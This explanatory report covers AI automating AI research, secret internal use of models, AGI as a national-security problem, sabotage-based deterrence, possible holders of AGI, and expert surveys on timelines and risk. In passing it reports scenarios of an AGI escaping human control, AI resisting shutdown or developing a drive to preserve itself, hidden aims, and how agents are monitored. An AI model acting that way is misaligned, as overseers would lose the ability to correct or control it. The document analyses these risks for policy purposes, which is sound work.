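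Chan and colleagues are more worried, but they mostly consider a later stage, when AI does all of the research. They cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, and the central estimates for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

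Training time and the supply of chips could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a laboratory that needed a full run for every generation could produce only about four a year, however fast its AI researchers thought. It might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training. The effect of limited chips is harder to judge. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether they do, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials.

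The most detailed figures on how much research AI does come from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

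According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Outsiders can't repeat the study, and the result would be too high if the grader overrated Claude's work. The rise since February is more reliable than the exact figure of 26%, unless the grading also changed.

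AI can do a large share of the work without doubling the pace of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to do half of the work instantly. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other tasks, which may matter more. Still, it is consistent with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

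Anthropic's own assessments need checking. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and judged that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised the size and framing of a survey on how staff used the model, and objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

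An intelligence explosion had probably not begun by September 2026, but the evidence does not rule one out within a few years. People disagree mostly about what happens when AI can do nearly all of the research, and nobody has data from that stage.

### Secret use inside a company

Most people would learn of an AGI when its developer released it, but the developer could have been using it for months by then. Companies already use models before releasing them. For example, the model behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof was stronger than the one the company was selling.

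An intelligence explosion would give a developer a stronger reason to delay releasing its model. Chips used to serve customers can't be used for research, and a model that speeds up research tenfold may be worth more to the developer in its own research than as a product. If the developer kept such a model to itself for six months, its next release could be five years ahead of what the public expected.

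Outsiders have few ways to tell how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot reveal this and that it takes direct evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders' evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

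Even within the company, few people may know what the systems are doing. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Software checked every action before the agents took it, and other software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these went to a person each week.

In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would raise the risk of losing control of an AGI and would concentrate power. If only a small group knew about the system, only that group could look for signs of hidden aims, and its members would have spent years hoping for the project to succeed. Many researchers who could find a mistake would never see the evidence. A few executives, perhaps with a few officials, would also decide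 whom the AGI obeys and what it is for before any legislature or court knew about the decision.

There are, however, serious security reasons not to announce an AGI immediately. As with the lone scientist, an announcement would alert spies and spur on close rivals, and it might also provoke a hostile government. A developer may need time to repair a dangerous flaw before criminals learn of it.

The security argument for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than for others. Thieves want the weights and the training method. They would gain little from the instructions that tell the AGI whom to obey, the list of people who can change those instructions, or the results of tests for hidden aims. A company could publish these and keep the rest secret. Deciding whether to reveal that the AGI exists is harder, because the public needs to know that fact most and rivals also want to know it most.

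Confidential inspection is a possible compromise. Chan and colleagues suggest regular reports to governments and outside auditors, and perhaps auditors who work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators. Such evaluators would help outsiders learn of an AGI sooner. But evaluators who depend on a company's invitation are in a weaker position than inspectors with a legal right of access, particularly if they find something the company wants to hide.

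### AGI as a national-security problem

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, put the problem to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. What would the government do, he asked, if a company announced that its next model could act as a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones? Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, set out five dangers:

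- **A decisive weapon.** The first state with AGI might launch a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back.
- **A shift in the balance of power.** AGI could change what wins wars, for instance by making forces easier to find or by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
- **Dangerous amateurs.** AGI could guide people without training through the steps of making a weapon.
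- **Artificial actors.** An AGI could escape human control and operate on its own across the internet.
- **Instability.** The pursuit of AGI could provoke the conflict it was supposed to deter.

Reducing all five dangers at once is hard. Keeping AGI in very few hands makes it harder for amateurs to get, but increases the chance that one state will have a decisive weapon. Giving it to many states reduces any one state's advantage, but makes theft or escape more likely.

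Developing AGI first may also matter less than talk of a decisive weapon suggests. Mitre notes that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more in military innovation than making the breakthrough first. An army may need years to change its equipment, training and command, even if its AGI designs the changes in hours. Cyberattack is an exception because the weapon is software and the targets are already online.

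In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre recommends that the government learn what the technology can do, experiment with military uses, and prepare for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. The experiments would include looking for routes to a decisive weapon. A rival that learned of this search might well become more afraid, so the advice could worsen the instability he warns about. RAND has also rehearsed such emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants face an acute crisis on the way to AGI and work out a response with a simulated national security adviser.

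### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence based on this incentive, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

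One advantage of the proposal is that it does not require states to trust each other or sign anything. Another is that the large powers already have the means to carry it out. A state that knew its data centres were vulnerable might accept inspections to convince others that it was not attempting a takeover.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage would probably not work. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed which step in AI research would justify an attack, and outsiders cannot see much of that research. Destroying a data centre might not stop a project that had copied its weights elsewhere. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas mutual sabotage requires it to attack first, while its rival is still building the system.

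False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Spies raise the alarm in 90% of the years when a rival is close and in 10% of the years when none is.

- correct alarms: 5% × 90% = 4.5%
- false alarms: 95% × 10% = 9.5%

About two in three alarms would be false, even though the spies are right 90% of the time. A government that waited for better evidence might act too late if progress had become ten times faster. Mitre also warns that the decision to act will depend on what states believe about each other's abilities and intentions, as well as on the facts.

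Chan and colleagues want states to clarify in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research. That would reduce the risk of a war caused by misunderstanding. It would not help states see what a rival is doing, so the threat of sabotage looks more useful as a reason to negotiate inspections than as a substitute for them.

### Four possible holders

A private company, one government, an international body or a large number of people could control the first AGI. Different people would be able to object under each arrangement.

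| Who controls AGI | Who can check the holder | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A private company | Directors, staff, courts, regulators and competitors | Outsiders learn too late, or the company no longer needs the people who might refuse |
| A national project | Legislature, courts, voters and rival states | Secrecy excludes the domestic checks, and rivals fear an attack |
| An international body | Member states and their inspectors | States refuse to join, deadlock it, or let one member take it over |
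| Many separate holders | Other holders with comparable systems | One of them causes harm that the others cannot stop |

By default, the first AGI is heading toward private control. A company has no army or power to tax, and a state can take it to court, so it starts with more checks on it than a government does. The checks inside the company are less dependable. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff had that power because OpenAI could not work without them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a future possible in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would have far fewer employees who could stop it by resigning.

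A national project would put AGI under officials whom voters can, in principle, remove. It could also pay for better protection against foreign spies. But secrecy weakens democratic control. Harry Truman was vice-president of the United States for almost three months without knowing about the atomic bomb project, and received a full briefing only after he became president. The same government would also command the army, the police and the AGI, a situation close to the one Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Even if a government only had the power to slow AI research, Chan and colleagues note that it could slow everyone except a favoured company.

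An international body would reduce the fear that one state was about to dominate the others, which is the appeal of Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's plan for a single project under the United Nations. The closest precedent failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear activities, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. If an international authority controlled the only AGI, there would be no stronger body above it, so its members would need a way to shut the AGI down without the consent of the authority's managers.

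Distributing AGI widely avoids a single ruler and lets people defend themselves with their own systems. But publishing the weights would not make everyone equally powerful, because a company with 100,000 chips could run vastly more copies than a person with one. Wide distribution also does little against attacks that have no good defence.

The number of holders matters less than whether they can act alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each possible holder has an independent 10% chance of wanting to misuse AGI in a catastrophic way:

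- one holder: **10%**
- three holders who must all approve any major use: 10% × 10% × 10% = **0.1%**
- ten holders who can each act alone: 1 − 0.9^10 = **65%** that at least one tries

Joint control looks by far the safest on these figures, though three governments that shared an ideology would not make independent decisions. Each could also veto good uses as well as bad ones. The 65% is the chance of an attempt rather than a catastrophe, because the other nine holders might stop it. If there is only one holder, there may be nobody able to stop an attempt.

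Institutions could share control of an AGI without a world government. For example, a company could run the AGI while a regulator and a court each had to approve specified uses, such as training a successor or giving it access to weapons. The regulator and court would need to understand what they were approving, and for that they may need AI systems that the company did not build. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools to strengthen the checks between their branches, require AI systems to follow the law, and give citizens timely access to systems that can help them detect and contest abuses. They warn that such safeguards can take years to establish, so work on them would have to start before anyone has an AGI.

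## What surveys at AI conferences found

The time available to build such safeguards depends on when AGI arrives. Researchers have polled one another about that date since 1972, mostly by asking people who attended or published at conferences. In many later surveys, they also asked how likely AGI is to end badly.

### Forecasts from 1972 to 2024

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled the participants in a lecture series at University College London in 1972. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). An informal poll at the AI@50 conference in 2006 produced even longer estimates. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of respondents thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought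 it would never happen. Many respondents were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

People who went to conferences on AGI were far more hopeful. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 attendees of one such conference in 2009, most of them active AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median dates for AI passing a Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. When some attendees asked which Turing test was meant, the surveyors told them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery.

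In a question similar to the later Prague one, Baum and his colleagues also asked how likely a strongly negative outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI able to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company seeking profit. The 21 attendees, all of whom had thought about AGI before, did not agree.

Two years later James Barrat and Goertzel emailed two questions to the people registered for AGI-11. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills, 2018) reports that 60 of more than 200 replied. Nearly half expected AGI, "however I define it", before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100. About 85% agreed that it would be a net positive for humankind. That question offered only "true" and "false", so someone who saw a 40% chance of catastrophe could have given the same answer as someone who saw none.

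In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected 170 answers from groups including the most cited AI authors, a Greek AI association and attendees of AGI meetings. The AGI groups supplied over 40% of the answers and gave the earliest dates.

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and got 352 answers. People can publish at either without caring about AGI, so this sample was much less likely to consist of enthusiasts than earlier samples. They asked the researchers to forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

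Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe a similar survey from 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors, received 524 replies and could use 296 of the forecasts. They set a lower bar than Grace had, asking when machines would collectively outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, but the date hardly changed. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. This group's combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. A group this small could have shifted that far by chance, but three years of progress had evidently not led its members to expect HLMI sooner.

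AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has since repeated the 2016 survey three times. Almost all the questions in the 2022 round were identical to the original ones, according to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The latest round is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

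| Year of answers | Who answered | Number | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI-09 attendees | 21 | AI passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | AGI-11 attendees | 60 | AGI, on each person's own definition | 2030–2049 (middle answer) |
| 2012–13 | Mixed expert groups | 170 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040 |
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
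| 2018 | Attendees in Stockholm and Prague | 164 | One system does 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 296 | Machines better at over 90% of economic tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2059 |
| 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | 2,778 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at six leading venues | 1,580 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2042 |

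Only the four "every task" rows use the same definition. In those rows, the forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved twelve years closer between the summer of 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT came out.

### The summer of 2018

Gruetzemacher and his colleagues at Auburn University ran their survey at three conferences. Two of them, ICML and IJCAI, took place one after the other in Stockholm in July, and the third was the Prague conference in August. They approached attendees at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. (Their paper gives a completion rate of 50.6% for Prague, but 45 out of the 120 addresses collected there is 37.5%.)

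They avoided the term AGI and every similar term. Instead they asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. In some questions many separate systems could divide the tasks between them, and in others a single broadly capable system had to do them all. The median answers, in years from 2018, were:

| What AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
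|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks, separate systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, separate systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, separate systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The respondents' answers in this table put AGI at about 2050 if it is defined as a system that can do 90% of paid tasks, and at 2068 if the threshold is 99%.

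The Prague attendees expected all of this sooner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for each person's job, region and gender. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the Prague attendees expected a single system in about half the time that the Stockholm attendees did. They were also more certain, with their 10% and 90% dates closer together. For the easiest scenario, half of all tasks, the difference between the two groups' dates was too small to be sure of.

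However, the model explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the dates people gave. Most of the disagreement was between people who went to the same conference and did similar work.

GoodAI and SingularityNET, Goertzel's company, ran their own poll in Prague, and news reports word its main result differently. Robitzski, in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, writes that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI "within 10 years", 28% said 20 years and 2% said never. Big Think's *artificial intelligence news* reports that 37% said "within five to 10 years", and Future Timeline rounds the figure up to nearly 40%.

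The difference matters because, if "five to ten years" was one of the options, there was presumably another for less than five years, which would put the share expecting human-level AI within a decade above 37%. The answers Robitzski lists add up to 67%, so a third of the respondents chose something he does not mention. Neither he nor Future Timeline gives the number of respondents or the exact question. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) calls the exercise a "practice survey" for a later global one, so its results deserve little weight. Both companies were also trying to build AGI and stood to benefit if it seemed close.

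The speakers were at least as divided as the audience. On the last day several of them guessed when AGI would arrive, almost entirely for fun. Marek Rosa of GoodAI said ten years, John Langford of Microsoft "maybe 20", Tomas Mikolov of Facebook 50, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber between 20 and 2,000. Goertzel picked 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and joked that he would delay AGI until then for the party. Irakli Beridze, who told the imaginary scientist not to publish, was more serious. He saw no sign that anyone was near AGI and thought it might never come.

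### How the question changes the answer

In 2016, Grace and her colleagues tested whether the wording of the question affected the forecast. Besides asking about HLMI, they asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Machines should therefore reach the occupation milestone no later than HLMI.

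The respondents put it about 75 years later. They gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years and the automation of all occupations a 50% chance within about 120. The gap has appeared in every round since:

- 2022: 2059 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations, a gap of **105 years**
- 2023: 2047 and 2116, a gap of **69 years**
- 2024: 2042 and 2098, a gap of **56 years**

AI Impacts put the HLMI question to only some of the participants, so the difference need not mean that any one person was inconsistent. But the groups were large and similar, so the wording must account for most of the difference. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the latest round do not know why the difference is so large. Perhaps respondents think of something like translating a page when they read "task" and of a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". Quoting 2098 as the surveyed researchers' forecast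 would be nearly as justified as quoting 2042.

The form of the question also affects the answers. A surveyor can ask for a date ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?") or a probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). Zhang and colleagues found that people asked for a date gave timelines 57% shorter than those implied by the answers of people asked for a probability. At that rate, a group whose probabilities implied 100 years would say 43 if asked for a date. The researchers usually combine the two sets of answers into a single figure that neither group gave.

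Survey results can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first published as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, because an expert who thought rapid progress almost certain might still expect most colleagues to say it hadn't happened. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

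### Who answers

The surveys at AGI conferences show the effect of sampling people who already believe AGI is coming. AI Impacts warns that the AGI-09 attendees were probably selected for optimism about how soon it will arrive, since few people would devote a career to something they did not expect to see. The same reasoning applies to the Prague attendees.

Selection can have a much larger effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event began was around 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Changes to the question and the two years between the surveys explain some of the gap, but people who fear AI are also the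 most likely to attend an event about its risks.

Nor does expertise consistently make forecasts earlier or later. Toby Walsh asked two groups of AI and robotics experts when computers would match people, and their median answers were 2065 and 2061. The median among 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing program was 2039. By 2024, the forecast from published researchers in the AI Impacts survey had moved most of the way to the readers' date. This doesn't prove the readers right, but it makes an early date harder to dismiss as a layman's error.

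Most people invited to these surveys do not reply. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. A low response rate biases the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. For example, if half of 1,000 researchers are worried about AGI, and 15% of the worried half reply but only 5% of the rest do, 75 of the 100 replies will come from worried researchers. The results would suggest that three-quarters of researchers are worried, and the error could not be detected from the replies alone.

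Surveyors can partly check for nonresponse bias by comparing known facts about the people who replied and those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues found that the researchers who replied had somewhat fewer citations and were more likely to work at universities, but saw no sign of serious bias. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups had responded at similar rates. These checks compare traits such as career and country, so they can't show whether the people who didn't reply hold different opinions.

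Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and those companies publish less than they used to. In interviews, some of their employees sound more alarmed than the average survey respondent. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes conversations with twelve current and former employees. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers found the twelve through personal contacts and admit that they are not representative of laboratory staff.

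### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

Respondents to Grace's 2016 survey divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers as 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Medians need not add up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues asked the same question in 2019, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Müller and Bostrom's earlier respondents were more pessimistic, giving about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad result, but they were answering a broader question.

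Since then AI Impacts has also asked directly about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

The median's rise to 10% probably doesn't mean that fear doubled in a year. People answer such questions in round numbers, and in the combined answers to the 2024 versions, 51% of respondents gave a figure of 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. If a few dozen of the 1,489 respondents had chosen 5% instead, it would have been lower. The mean, which takes every answer into account, rose only from about 16% to 18%. It is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

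The result does not depend on a single wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four versions. Three versions had a median answer of 5%, and the fourth had a median of 10%. Respondents who gave high figures were not necessarily pessimistic overall. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

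Extinction is not what most of them worry about first, though. In 2024 AI Impacts listed possible developments over the next thirty years and asked how concerning each was. Portfolio reports these shares for "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- AI making false information easier to spread: **83%**
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale: **77%**
- dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality: **69–72%**
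- a powerful AI with badly set goals: **46%**

In another study, more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. A person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still spend more time worrying about fake videos, which already exist.

Respondents to the Prague poll also worried more about what people would do with AI than about the machines themselves, as had the conference's speakers. According to Future Timeline, 59% of the responses named military uses as a threat to be solved and 39% named surveillance.

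Support for safety research has grown more steadily than fear of extinction. In 2016, 47% of surveyed researchers wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a share of 68%, and in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. "Safety" in the 2021 paper covered making systems robust and trustworthy in general, so a researcher could agree without having a view on AGI.

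### Why experts disagree

Severin Field emailed roughly 1,090 people to find out why these estimates differ so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists, and asked how far the respondents agreed with nine statements.

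The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch off a misbehaving one, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They would also like AGI sooner. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. These views correspond roughly to the obedient and the hostile AGI in the Prague question.

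Field also asked about technical ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. 63% of his respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew such ideas were less inclined to see AI as a controllable tool. For example, 15% of the people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

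Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. His data are consistent with this but support it only weakly. The strongest correlation he reports between familiarity and these beliefs is −0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When he gave respondents a short text to read, which for some was an argument for taking the risk seriously, their views shifted too little to measure reliably. If ignorance were the main cause, a good explanation should have had more effect, although people can learn only a little from a few minutes of reading.

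Most respondents (about 77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, so some respondents must believe that the risk is both exaggerated and worth worrying about. That position is coherent, though it gets little attention in public debate.

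Opinion on the intelligence explosion may have changed more. In 2016 Grace's team asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. Half put the chance at 40% or lower, and only 29% put it above 60%. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a risk can be severe without being likely and 25 interviews are too few to represent the field.

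### How the old forecasts have fared

Most of Michie's respondents said a human-level machine was at least 50 years away. They have been right so far, since nobody had built one when the 50 years ended in 2022.

The AGI-09 attendees may have been too cautious about when AI would pass a Turing test. They gave it an even chance of happening by 2040, but according to the *Nature* comment of early 2026, current systems already meet Turing's standard. The attendees also thought an extra $100 billion of funding would change the dates by only a few years, though a typing error meant some of them were asked about $1 billion instead. Companies have since spent far more than $100 billion, and it is hard to believe progress would have been nearly as fast without the money.

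Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to score because researchers disagree about whether it has already arrived. The news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers in the first days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, while 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The 22.3% is 23 people, so even if the sample was random, the true share could be from about 15% to 31%. The forecast by 37% of respondents in Prague that AGI would arrive within ten years runs until 2028, and it has already come true if those 23 people are right.

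Narrower predictions can be checked, and several have come true early. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed its proposed solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. If the proof stands, it arrived about fourteen years before the deadline, though one event cannot show that the 30% estimate was wrong.

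The repeated surveys contain a more general sign that researchers have underestimated AI. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, though only eight years had passed. Well-calibrated forecasters would be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, but since 2022 these researchers have been surprised only by fast progress.

Knowing how to build AI evidently does not make a person good at forecasting it. Simple arithmetic shows that some of the 2018 answers were implausible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed their respondents a chart on which the computation used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months, and asked whether this would continue. The respondents' combined answer put the chance of it continuing for ten years above 75%. Ten years of such doubling multiplies the computation by about 20 billion. If a training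 run cost $1 million in 2018 and computing then became a hundred times cheaper, the 2028 run would cost about $200 trillion, more than the world's yearly output. About a quarter of the experts also gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one uncertain event in the next few years.

People who forecast regularly may do better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a forecasting exercise about 2025, in which the combined predictions were about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue. The participants' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, twelve years earlier than the AI Impacts figure. However, they had volunteered, and accurate predictions of benchmark scores a year ahead don't guarantee accurate predictions about the end of the decade.

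### What a policymaker can use

These surveys do not give ministers a usable date for AGI. The same group of researchers can give 2042 or 2098, and surveying a different conference moves the answer by decades. The range of estimates is more informative than the median. In 2023, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. A government that prepares for much less likely floods has no reason to wait until the median year to prepare for HLMI.

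The risk figures are no more exact, but many decisions don't require exact figures. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth and cost 0.1% of what the catastrophe would. It is worth having whenever the risk is above 1%, so the 2% median of 2019 and the 18% mean of 2024 lead to the same decision. If the measure costs ten times as much, the risk has to exceed 10%. The latest median is exactly 10%, so the surveys don't help. They support cheap precautions fairly well, but the minister needs better evidence for expensive ones.

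The surveys also show no consensus on policy. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, while 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% since the previous round. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow development or stop it altogether. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of that summer, but the later poll was much smaller and used a different question.

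Delay is also a problem. The newest large survey was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, and its respondents had never seen the models that set off the AGI claims of 2026. More frequent surveys would help with that, but not with the loss of the respondents best placed to see an AGI coming, which is likely to get worse. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, published authors will be less and less likely to have seen the strongest models, and a government will have to get its warning from inspectors inside the laboratories.

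## What panels and open letters by researchers recommended

When a panel of leading AI researchers addressed the risk of losing control of AI in 2009, its main message to the public was not to worry. Unlike survey respondents, who answer alone and never have to defend their answers, the panel's members had to agree on a text and put their names to it.

### The 2009 panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the panel while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI asked the panel to consider whether and when machines might match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears of losing control of them, including I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It also asked the panel to discuss whether researchers needed guidelines and whether autonomous systems needed built-in limits.

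Nineteen of the panel's 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), admit that they chose the site mainly because it is "a fabulous place" for such a meeting, though they liked the association with 1975. They limited the comparison because the biologists had been responding to a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

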